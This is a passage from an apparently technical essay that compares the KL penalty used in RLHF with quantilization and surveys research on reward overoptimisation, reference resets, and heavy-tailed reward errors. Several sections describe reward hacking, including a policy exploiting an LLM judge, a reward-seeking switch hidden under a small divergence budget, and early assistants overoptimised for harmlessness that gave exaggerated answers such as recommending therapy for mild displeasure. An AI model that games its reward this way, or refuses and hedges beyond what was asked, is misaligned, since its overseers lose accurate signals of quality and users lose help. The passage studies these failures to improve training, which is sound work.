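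Gillen also explains how to train such an agent with the ordinary KL objective. If β is 1 and the reward is log L(y), the optimal policy is proportional to ρ(y)L(y). This policy is a quantilizer if L is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Replacing the sharp threshold with a smooth step avoids the infinite penalty from log 0. So RLHF developers could have approximated a quantilizer by changing only the reward.

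### A controller for comparable runs

Ziegler and colleagues let β vary in some experiments for a more mundane reason, to make training runs comparable. They fixed a target divergence K, and at each update they calculated

e = (KL(π, ρ) − K) / K, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2,

and then set

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1e).

Suppose the target divergence is 10 nats, β is 0.1 and the policy's divergence has reached 11 nats. The relative error e is then 0.1, and β rises by 1 per cent, to 0.101. At 16 nats the relative error would be 0.6, but the limit cuts it to 0.2, so β rises by only 2 per cent. Doubling β takes about 35 updates of that size. When the divergence is below its target, β falls and the policy can move further away.

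The adaptive version of PPO works on the same principle but changes β much more abruptly, and at 16 nats it would double β at once. It also limits the size of each policy update, whereas Ziegler and colleagues controlled the policy's total distance from a fixed reference.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives no reason for its targets of 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description, or for the 8 used in a simulated sentiment experiment. For a quantilizer, 10 nats corresponds to a q of about 1/22,000 and 6 nats to about 1/400. Under Taylor's rule, the designer would be accepting a multiple of hidden cost 55 times as large for positive text as for descriptive text, and it is hard to think of a reason for that.

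The controller also keeps the same target, such as 10 nats, however inaccurate the reward model is, whereas Gillen's method would allow less optimisation against a worse proxy. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues used fixed coefficients of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, again without explaining the choice.

Making policies comparable remained one reason for choosing a particular β. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) compares ordinary rewards with rewards passed through a log-sigmoid function, which levels off at high scores. The researchers chose β so that the trained policies would end at matching KL divergences, which required smaller values for the transformed rewards. They explain that the transformation stops a policy from diverging further to increase rewards that have already levelled off.

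A sigmoid is a smooth step, so this is close to Gillen's recipe for a quantilizer. The optimal policy favours responses above a soft threshold and gains almost nothing by distinguishing between very high scores. But the explanation is about how to use a KL budget, and the budget's size was chosen to make the comparison fair, without any estimate of harm.

### Tuning by measured quality

Stiennon and colleagues gave developers a better guide, a curve showing where further optimisation starts to make summaries worse. Three of their policies shared a reward model and a starting point. With β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, their KL divergences from that starting point were 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving β raised the divergence fivefold. If rewards were normally distributed, halving β would raise the exact optimum's divergence fourfold, because that divergence is proportional to 1/β². A modest change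 in β can therefore greatly change the amount of optimisation.

Their two main models both used a penalty coefficient of 0.05, without a stated reason. The smaller model ended at a KL divergence of 18 nats and the larger at 14. For quantilizers, those divergences would correspond to limits of about 66 million and 1.2 million times the reference policy's hidden cost. A team trying to keep that multiple fixed would have controlled the divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues did in their style tasks, or, better, the density ratio.

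One phrase in the paper recalls quantilization. Stiennon and colleagues describe best-of-n as "effectively a mildly optimized policy requiring no training", and MIRI researchers called the aim behind quantilizers "mild optimization". Christiano, who knew Taylor's work, co-wrote the paper. However, "mildly optimized" is also ordinary English, it has no citation, and it describes best-of-n instead of the penalty.

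Bai and colleagues describe an earlier plot that resembles quantilization even more closely. They say Stiennon and colleagues generated N samples and plotted the average reward of the top k against a divergence of log(N/k). Picking at random from the top k of N samples is the practical way to build a quantilizer with q = k/N, and log(N/k) is that quantilizer's divergence. Stiennon and colleagues therefore appear to have plotted the performance of approximate quantilizers, whether or not anyone thought of them that way. They used the plot to study the reward and did not derive an acceptable q from it.

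Bai and colleagues suppose that reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence because the policy had changed only a little. A small change of size ε alters the expected reward in proportion to ε but the divergence in proportion to ε², so the change in reward is proportional to the square root of the divergence. They suggest using this relation to predict how far a policy must move to reach a given reward. That helps a developer plan a training run, but it can't show when the policy has moved too far, because it predicts only the proxy reward.

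"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" used a coefficient of only 0.001 and says that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1. If two responses' scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one is predicted to win only 52.5 per cent of comparisons.

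Many of Bai and colleagues' early policies were overoptimised for harmlessness. They gave exaggerated answers to any sensitive question, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed slight displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the reward model's data, while their helpfulness scores still had room to rise. A larger β would have held back both scores. Bai and colleagues instead trained on a larger share of prompts that called for helpful answers, which partly solved the problem.

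### The penalty as early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation much more thoroughly. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

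With d for the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(a − b d);
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The peak is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n loses its whole gain when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning loses its gain at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the formula correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

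If developers had such a curve for their own reward model, they could stop at the peak. Larger proxy reward models had later and higher peaks. Surprisingly, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a budget that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

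They also varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not change the gold score at any given divergence, an effect "akin to early stopping". The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They therefore used no KL penalty in their other reinforcement learning experiments. They caution that this finding may be sensitive to other training settings, and they tested only one combination of policy and reward model size.

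On this evidence, β is a way to choose when to stop optimising, and the right point is where measured quality peaks. Taylor's rule for q, by contrast, concerns unmeasured costs. The experiment has no such costs because the gold score stands for everything people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that labels can also differ from what people intend, which would be a further source of overoptimisation.

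"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" cites Taylor's paper on quantilizers once, in a list of approaches for reducing overoptimisation. It doesn't discuss quantilization or Taylor's rule for choosing q, and the citation is separate from the experiments on the penalty. So by 2022, researchers at OpenAI regarded quantilization as relevant to overoptimisation, but they tuned the penalty by experiment.

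Their formula also implies that fresh feedback would help. Suppose developers divide a run into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each. If a and b stay the same and the stages' distances add up to d, the predicted gain increases by b d log k. At the distance where a single run's gain would peak, four stages would give about 2.4 times as much. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail for very short stages.

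*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits training without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality, the formula had half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers did not eliminate overoptimization, and developers who use these methods still have to choose how far to let the model move from its starting point.

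### Reported coefficients

The table lists the reported values of β and the reasons for them. The values are not directly comparable, because doubling every reward and β together leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and each team scaled its rewards differently.

| Work | β | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | varied to reach 6 or 10 nats | comparable runs |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 0.1 for news, 0.03 for Reddit | none |
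| Stiennon and colleagues, main models | 0.05 | none |
| Bai and colleagues | 0.001 | follows earlier work, perhaps unnecessary |
| Gao and colleagues, most experiments | 0 | penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores |
| *Transforming and Combining Rewards* | 0.057 to 0.32 | matching divergences |
| *DAPO* | 0 | unnecessary for long reasoning |

### Rewards from checkable answers

The developers of *DAPO* removed the penalty when they trained a reasoning model on automatically checked answers, and other teams have also removed it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, name the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo, and the 2026 recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also omit the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues explain that the penalty slows training and may not improve results, citing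 Gao and colleagues for the second point. Gao and colleagues' evidence came from learned reward models, but it became a reason to drop the penalty in training that didn't use a reward model.

A reward can be unreliable even when the answer is checkable. Developers often add a reward for correct formatting, and a policy can concentrate on that. When correct answers take many forms, developers may use a language model as the judge. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics with a somewhat larger model judging its answers. The policy learned to exploit the judge even though the judge could see the correct answers, and true accuracy collapsed.

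Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the policy gradient. This steers training towards flat optima, where small changes to the model hardly alter the reward. They reason that exploitable errors tend to be narrow peaks in the reward. In their experiments, the new penalty worked better than a KL penalty, both with learned reward models and in mathematics. However, their theory assumes continuous actions, and a policy could still settle in a broad region where the reward is wrong. The method also doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the original model, and such a limit is the one thing that quantilization and the KL penalty have in common.

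Lambert notes that the penalty remains standard in RLHF, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that also covers later work, reports that most papers include it.

### Moving the reference policy

Some developers keep the penalty but replace its reference model. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes an early case with several rounds of training. The first round used a model trained on demonstrations as the reference, and the second used the model produced by the first.

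During a long run on checkable rewards, the ProRL method periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and resets the optimiser. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the divergence from a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also describes these resets. ProRL's developers value the penalty because it keeps the output varied and reduces overfitting to spurious rewards, and they reset the reference so that the model can continue to improve.

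But the penalty is meant to cause some stalling. At the optimum, any further gain in reward would be offset by an equal or larger increase in the KL penalty, so the policy stops changing. The ProRL developers treated this as an obstacle, whereas a designer who had chosen β to limit hidden harm would take it as a sign that the limit was working.

After a reset, the new penalty is zero at the current policy, however far that policy is from the original model. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million under the original model, and each stage may move the policy by at most 1 nat from its current reference. The table shows the fastest possible rise:

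| Stage | Highest probability of the output | KL from stage's reference (nats) | KL from original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 13.8 |

If the developer resets the reference after each stage, two stages of 1 nat each take the policy 8.7 nats from where it began, and a third can make the output certain. A limit of 3 nats from a fixed reference would never allow this. Quantilization has the same weakness if the base distribution moves, because its caps multiply. With either method, a developer who wants a fixed bound has to limit the number of resets or separately measure the distance from the original model.

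Resets may nevertheless reduce exploitation in practice. Ackermann and colleagues found that they led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate, and that they improved results on Reddit summaries. If resets do reduce exploitation, total distance from the original model is a poor guide to that risk, at least for these models and rewards. These findings support resetting, but not any bound on unmeasured harm.

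### Reward or loss

Developers also differ in how the penalty enters the gradient. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted it from the reward. GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response with the average of several responses to the same prompt, adds an estimate of the divergence directly to the training loss. The estimate is correct on average, but its gradient isn't the gradient of that divergence.

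The survey gives the contribution of GRPO's penalty to each token's update as β(ρ/π − 1), where ρ and π are the token's probabilities under the reference and current policies. A penalty in the reward contributes −β log(π/ρ) instead. For a token that has become ten times likelier, GRPO's penalty contributes −0.9β and the reward penalty −2.3β. For one that has become a thousand times likelier, the contributions are −0.999β and −6.9β. GRPO's contribution is therefore nearly the same in both cases.

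This is because averaging over the policy's own tokens cancels the factor π, leaving Σ ρ ∇log π, the gradient for supervised training on text from the reference policy. Like the supervised losses in earlier text generators, it only weakly restrains outputs that the reference policy almost never produces. The correction levels off as the density ratio grows, so a designer trying to cap that ratio would be unlikely to choose it.

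### Staying close without a penalty

In a forum discussion of the argument that the penalty amounts to Bayesian inference, Jacob Hilton, a co-author of the study with gold reward models, suggested that developers could remove the penalty from the reward if they tuned PPO well. PPO already limits how fast the policy changes, and Hilton expected almost any reasonable limit to work as long as developers optimised only a little. In that study, Gao and colleagues report that PPO's own limit slowed the growth of divergence and seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

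Another participant wanted the penalty mainly to maintain exploration and to slow the policy enough for the reward model to keep up. This was apparently Christiano, since a later reply attributes a similar view to "Paul". Slowing the policy makes sense if people keep updating the reward model, whereas quantilization limits the total departure from a trusted distribution, however quickly it happens. So even the person who had compared the penalty to quantilizing in 2019 seems to have had a different purpose in mind when discussing how to use it.

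A model trained with reinforcement learning may also stay fairly close to its starting point without any explicit restraint. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which Lambert summarises, compares reinforcement learning with supervised training on new tasks. Among the many policies that do well on a task, reinforcement learning tended to find ones that diverged less from the original model. Models also forgot more of their earlier abilities the further they moved from the original. The divergence, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

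If the reward depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong, the closest policy to the original that always succeeds is the original policy restricted to correct answers and rescaled. If the original model answers correctly 20 per cent of the time, this policy makes each correct answer five times as likely, and its KL divergence from the original is log 5, or 1.6 nats. This policy is a quantilizer with q = 0.2, though nobody chose q, which is the original model's success rate.

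Actual training only tends in this direction. It can also make the model concentrate on a few of the correct answers, and *Scaling Up RL* kept its KL penalty partly to prevent this loss of variety. If the original model solves a problem once in a million attempts, even the successful policy closest to it has to make some answers a million times more likely.

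## When was quantilization used to justify the penalty?

Since 2020, several writers have compared the KL penalty to quantilization, but few have used quantilization to justify it. The clearest comparison in a research paper appeared in October 2024, five years after the penalty was first used in RLHF. Researchers who wanted a theoretical justification mostly turned to Bayesian inference or to robustness to errors in the reward.

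### Comparisons since 2020

A writer might claim that the penalty is a form of quantilization, that it only resembles quantilization, or that quantilization explains why the penalty works. The forum comment that calls the penalty accidental quantilization comes closest to equating the two. It probably dates from 2025 or later, since it mentions coding agents.

In an earlier forum note about language models rather than the penalty, RyanCarey (2021, *RyanCarey's Shortform*) modelled GPT-3 itself as a quantilizer. A prompt selects the human texts that begin with it, so q is the probability that a person would write that prompt. This probability is tiny for a long prompt, and RyanCarey considered the resulting guarantees very weak. If it is 10⁻²⁰, hidden costs could be 10²⁰ times their average over human text.

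Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) mainly argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the KL penalty can fail. But they also call quantilization "a closely related approach" to KL regularisation, citing Taylor, Everitt and Carey, and their reason for using the penalty resembles Taylor's. They say that if a very bad outcome is unlikely under the reference policy, the penalty keeps it very unlikely. A quantilizer with a moderate q does keep such an outcome very unlikely, but a KL limit has to be extremely tight to do the same.

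The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* asks whether language models behave well because they stay close to a trusted model. It notes that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found bizarre ways to score, and gives the hypothetical example of blowing up a burning building to get someone out quickly. Language models seemed to do this less. A reader doubted that the penalty was responsible, arguing that it mostly acts on sentences and that a model could still write "long beautiful paragraphs" leading up to blatant reward hacking.

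The formula supports the reader's doubt. Switching to a plan that the reference policy follows one time in a thousand adds at most 6.9 nats to the penalty, however long the response is, while odd wording adds to it at almost every token.

Another reader, commenting on brook's introductory post on quantilizers, argued that the important contribution was Taylor's optimality proof, not the idea of staying close to a safe policy, which RLHF already uses. Taylor proved that quantilizers are optimal when designers know only the base policy's average hidden cost. The reader added that best-of-n and perfect KL-constrained training are optimal by other criteria, but that PPO seems to have trouble reaching the best trade-off between reward and divergence. The GPT-2 experiments support the point about PPO.

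This objection seems right. The theorem distinguishes quantilization, but it does not cover a KL penalty. Without the theorem, only the advice to stay near a reference distribution remains, and control theorists were already following that advice in 2006.

### The Bayesian reading

In 2022, Korbak and colleagues offered a justification that does not depend on the reward being wrong. It rests on the identity behind the formula for the optimal policy, π_opt: the penalised reward equals a constant minus β KL(π, π_opt). Training therefore brings π as close as possible to π_opt, which they interpret as a Bayesian posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference, where they approximate a posterior with the closest distribution in a manageable family. On this interpretation the penalty is essential to the problem, because without it there is no posterior to approximate.

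Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, prove the same equivalence and point out a weakness. The developer never chooses the target distribution directly, because it depends on the reward and on β, a hyperparameter they describe as "without a clear meaning". They would rather define the target first and then train the model towards it. This allows goals for the output as a whole, such as having half of all texts mention women, which a score for a single text can't express. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), extends the approach to pretraining, where a model can learn from the start to imitate text conditioned on how well it matches human preferences.

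Quantilization fits the same framework. Conditioning on a response being in the top fraction q of the reference distribution gives exactly the q-quantilizer, provided the cutoff falls between two responses and doesn't split the probability of one. In the three-response example, conditioning on a reward of at least 1 gives the uncommon response a probability of 0.99 and the rare one 0.01. The KL optimum also keeps the common response, because a low reward is evidence against a response but never rules it out. In a reply to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another writer noted that a model trained on data with recorded rewards could quantilize by conditioning on a reward in the top 5 per cent.

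So the Bayesian reading can justify either rule, depending on what the developer thinks the reward is evidence of. It explains why someone would start from ρ but doesn't show that exp(r/β) is the right weight for the evidence.

*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the identity to measure how far an imperfectly trained policy is from the posterior. If the policy's penalised reward is ε below the optimum, its divergence from the posterior is ε/β. A shortfall of 0.01 therefore means a divergence of 0.2 nats at β = 0.05, but 10 nats at β = 0.001. With a very weak penalty, a policy can be nearly optimal and still be far from the posterior.

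The identity also describes only the distribution of outputs, not how the network produces them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) calls it plausible but uncertain that RLHF produces a predictive model that acts as if conditioned on something, rather than an agent that pursues reward. In one of its scenarios, training first produces a model that predicts a very helpful agent, then removes everything except that agent's optimisation process. The two kinds of model could give identical responses during training but behave differently afterwards.

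### Robustness to a wrong reward

Another justification is much closer to Taylor's reasoning, because it assumes an adversary who tampers with the reward. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that the best policy for a regularised objective also maximises a different, worst-case reward without regularisation. The adversary picks that reward to make the agent's best result as low as possible, with a penalty for departing from the original reward. Their main example of regularisation is the entropy bonus.

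Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out what the adversary can do under a KL penalty. In the notation of RLHF, the adversary may subtract Δ(y) from the reward of each response as long as

Σ ρ(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

By the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, no such change lowers the policy's expected reward by more than β KL(π, ρ). The worst change is Δ(y) = β log[π(y)/ρ(y)], which is the penalty. The penalised reward is therefore the policy's lowest expected reward under any change within this budget.

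In the three-response example at β = 1, the adversary lowers the reward of the rare response by 4.72 and the uncommon response by 0.72, but has to raise the reward of the common response by 0.28. All three then have a reward of 0.28, so the agent has no reason to change its policy. Brekelmans and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world where an agent earned 5 for picking up a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. When the agent was next to the pill, the adversary reduced the reward for moving towards it and increased the reward for moving towards the water.

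Taylor's theorem also has an adversary, but this one can impose any non-negative cost whose average under ρ is at most k. The difference matters most for rare responses. If a response has a probability of one in a million and β is 1, the KL adversary can't lower the response's reward by more than log 1,000,000, or about 13.8, however much it raises other responses' rewards. With k = 1, Taylor's adversary can impose a cost of a million on the same response.

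A KL penalty thus protects against reward errors that stay moderate even for very rare outputs, while a quantilizer also protects against errors that may be enormous on those outputs. This is the most precise sense in which quantilization's logic justifies the penalty, and the justification is only partial. Brekelmans and colleagues mention learning from human preferences as a relevant application, but their examples are grid worlds and single decisions.

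### Pessimism about unfamiliar outputs

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on a fixed batch of data, suggests a related argument. Many of its methods are pessimistic, meaning that they estimate an action's value near the low end of its plausible range, so the agent avoids actions that the data cover poorly. A reward model in RLHF also learns from a limited batch, mostly from models near the reference policy, so a high density ratio suggests that the policy has moved towards responses that the data cover poorly. Stiennon and colleagues wanted outputs to resemble those the reward model had seen for this reason, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) also lists overfitting to the reward model among the problems that the penalty can prevent.

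To make the argument precise, suppose that training has reduced the reward model's average squared error under ρ to s². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the average error under the new policy to

s √(exp(D₂(π, ρ))),

where D₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2. If s is 0.1, the limit in the three-response example is 0.37 for the KL optimum at β = 1 and 2.9 at β = 0.5. So this argument leads to a penalty on the order-2 divergence instead of the KL divergence. It also implies that developers can weaken the penalty as they collect more comparisons, because s falls.

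### A principle or a stopgap?

Korbak also presented the Bayesian argument in an online post, and readers disagreed about whether closeness to the original model is worth wanting for its own sake. One reader, apparently Christiano, liked separating the choice of a target from training towards it, but thought that models should often converge on a single answer because the best action is usually not random. He argued that a developer who wants ten different answers can reward variety directly, and that a developer whose reward leaves out something important should improve it. He wrote that staying close to the original distribution "feels like more of a hack" by comparison.

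A second reader replied that this assumes feedback will eventually be good enough even for something as hard as telling the truth. If it never is, staying close to existing data remains an important defence against the model exploiting bad feedback. The same reader wanted RLHF to produce a genuine conditional of the original model, because someone who mainly wants accurate predictions about the world has a principled reason to stay near the data.

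Korbak answered that web text may already come fairly close to human preferences, in which case the reward model would have to be accurate only for similar text. Korbak added that a Bayesian shouldn't trust a reward model blindly in any case. In another reply, Korbak traced the dispute to differences in what people want from a language model. Staying close to the original model may be useful only as a means if the model is meant to make decisions, but may have value in itself if the model is meant to be a source of knowledge and common sense. Another reader was unconvinced, calling the penalty an optimisation hack and saying that anyone who values diversity should put it in the objective.

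Much of this disagreement is about how good feedback will become. Christiano, if it was him, also wanted the policy to change slowly enough for the reward model to keep up, so both sides saw a use for restraining the policy while reward models are poor. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states the stopgap view more bluntly, calling the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing it, which is also true of a quantilizer. None of the arguments in the debate relies on Taylor's theorem, even though it addresses the problem of bad feedback.

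### What each account predicts

The accounts give a developer different advice:

| Account | What should set β or its equivalent | Suitable reference policy | Suitable measure of closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilization | highest acceptable hidden cost | one that is safe to sample from | largest density ratio |
| Bayesian inference | how strongly reward counts as evidence | an honest prior over text | KL, or any other method of approximating the posterior |
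| Adversarial reward | how large reward errors can be | one under which large errors are rare | KL if errors have small exponential moments |
| Pessimism | how much comparison data there is | the source of the comparisons | order-2 divergence |
| Stopgap | how well the reward model keeps up | a recent policy may do | anything that slows the policy |

The accounts of the penalty differ most clearly on checkable rewards. According to Lambert, developers have returned to a small fixed coefficient, such as 0.05 in the open-instruct training code, or dropped the penalty in many recipes for reasoning models. The pessimistic and stopgap accounts predict that developers would drop it, since an exact check stays accurate as the policy changes. Quantilization gives a reason to keep the penalty, because a correct answer can still cause harm that the check doesn't detect. The Bayesian account also gives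 a reason to keep it if the developer wants varied output.

Preserving variety can require a different regulariser. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) argues that a KL penalty can nearly eliminate minority preferences. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one answer to another and the reference policy is neutral between them. At β = 0.05, the KL-optimal policy gives the less popular answer about once in 3,300 responses. Giving each answer as often as people prefer it would require β = 1 and a reference policy that favours neither answer, even if the original model favoured one.

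The accounts also differ on whether the reference policy can be reset during training. On the Bayesian account, a reset turns the posterior into a new prior, so further training on the same reward counts the same evidence again. On the quantilization account, a reset replaces the trusted distribution with one that nobody has vetted. A reset is acceptable only under the stopgap account, provided that the reward remains accurate for the policy's new outputs.

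## Does the penalty give the protection that quantilization promises?

The KL penalty gives only part of the protection that quantilization promises. It works well when large reward errors are very rare under the reference policy and the trained policy stays fairly close to that reference. It can fail when a few outputs have enormous errors, or when the reference policy gives some probability to behaviour that the people it imitates would never show. A quantilizer handles enormous errors much better, but faults in its base distribution affect it in the same way.

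### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL limit does not bound the average of a heavy-tailed cost. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso apply the same fact to the reward. They write the proxy reward as the true value of an output plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and the true value is not, some policies with a KL divergence close to zero earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no gain in true value.

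The construction starts with a high threshold t. The new policy raises the total probability of all outputs that score above t to c/t, for some constant c, and scales every other output down slightly. Each of the favoured outputs is worth more than t, so together they add about c or more to the average reward. They add roughly

(c/t) · log(1/p)

to the divergence, where p is their total probability under the reference policy. When the tail is heavy, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

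Suppose that, under the reference policy, the proxy reward's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. A new policy follows the reference 99,999 times in 100,000 and otherwise draws from the outputs whose error is above a million. This raises the average proxy reward by 15, while the KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.0003 nats. A higher threshold can raise the reward more with a smaller divergence. The true value hardly changes, because nearly every output still comes from the reference policy.

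This policy relies on a density ratio of about 10¹³. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 allows a ratio of at most 100, and the average error in its slice could not exceed about 7.

However, a quantilizer can still select for errors in the reward. Kwa and colleagues also consider an optimiser that, like a quantilizer, samples from the reference policy's outputs above a reward threshold. They assume that the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true value then falls back to the reference policy's average, because a very high score is almost always the result of a huge error. So a quantilizer with a tiny q would gain nothing in this setting, though it would do no harm either. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for ending up with a policy about as good as the original model, since real damage requires the extreme outputs to be harmful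 as well as overrated.

Bounding the reward prevents the problem but can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with a clipped reward has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Light-tailed errors

The penalty does much better when the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other. The exact KL optimum multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β). With r = value + error, this factor equals exp(value/β) times exp(error/β), so the policy selects for value and error separately. If both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then at β = 0.5 their averages each rise by 2, at a divergence of 4 nats. Half of the apparent improvement is therefore real, and weakening the penalty raises both averages further. Kwa and colleagues prove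 that the true value rises without limit as β approaches zero, provided that it has no upper bound under the reference policy.

Whether the error is independent of the true value matters as much as how heavy its tails are. Suppose the true value is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. This error averages zero at every true value, and its tail is light. But a response can only get a proxy score of 6 by having a true value six standard deviations above average or, if its true value is average, an error of three standard deviations, which is far more likely. The highest scores therefore go almost entirely to mediocre responses, and as the threshold rises, the average true value of the responses above it falls to zero.

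Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, to find out which case applies to real reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

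Samples of this size give little information about outputs that occur one time in a billion, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring sequences, using gradients to choose which tokens to swap. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary Llama output, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, so the construction would be a very poor way to increase reward for these models.

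This result favours the penalty, but the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove light-tailed errors. Light tails also leave overoptimisation unexplained. Gao and colleagues had seen true quality fall as the proxy score rose, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality, though they say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain RLHF's success.

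### A reference policy that only predicts people

Even if developers calculate the divergence accurately, they may be measuring it from the wrong policy. They want the model to stay close to what trustworthy people would do, but they can only keep it close to a model that predicts people. Cohen and colleagues argue that a small divergence from the predictor does not imply a small divergence from the people.

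Suppose people never take a certain action, but a predictor trained on their behaviour gives it a probability of 1 per cent. The predictor is still good, since its KL divergence, averaged over what people do, is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the predictor incurs no penalty, but its divergence from people's behaviour is infinite because it sometimes takes that action.

Cohen and colleagues then show that an ideal predictor has to leave room for such behaviour. Their predictor considers every computable hypothesis about how people act, weights each by its simplicity, and updates the weights as evidence arrives. Each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its initial weight. The argument has four steps:

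1. Take any hypothesis about people, and choose a simple event that has never happened before.
2. Form a second hypothesis, under which people behave exactly as in the first until the event happens and pursue maximum reward from then on. Its program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which is small if the event and the reward are easy to describe.
3. The two hypotheses have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of past data can separate them. The second keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
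4. When the event happens, the predictor therefore gives at least 2^−Δ of its probability to reward-seeking behaviour. An agent can switch to that behaviour for a total divergence of at most 0.69Δ nats.

If Δ were 20 bits, the predictor would reserve about one part in a million of its probability, and the switch would add at most 13.9 nats to the KL divergence over the agent's whole life. More training data barely helps. As the data grows, the simplest unprecedented events occur in it, but the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The result would be the same even if the people in the data were entirely safe.

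Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, does worse than KL divergence, and they do not blame KL divergence in particular. Under a limit of 0.1, an agent could take the highest-reward action a tenth of the time even if the reference policy never took it. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

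### The silent teacher

The proof concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. The agent earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies, which a small classifier scored from 0 to 1.

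A fixed β proved hard to tune. When it was low, the agent found a strategy with such high reward that the penalty became negligible, and when it was high, the agent never started learning. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a set limit on divergence over the whole 256-token conversation, and trained agents with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

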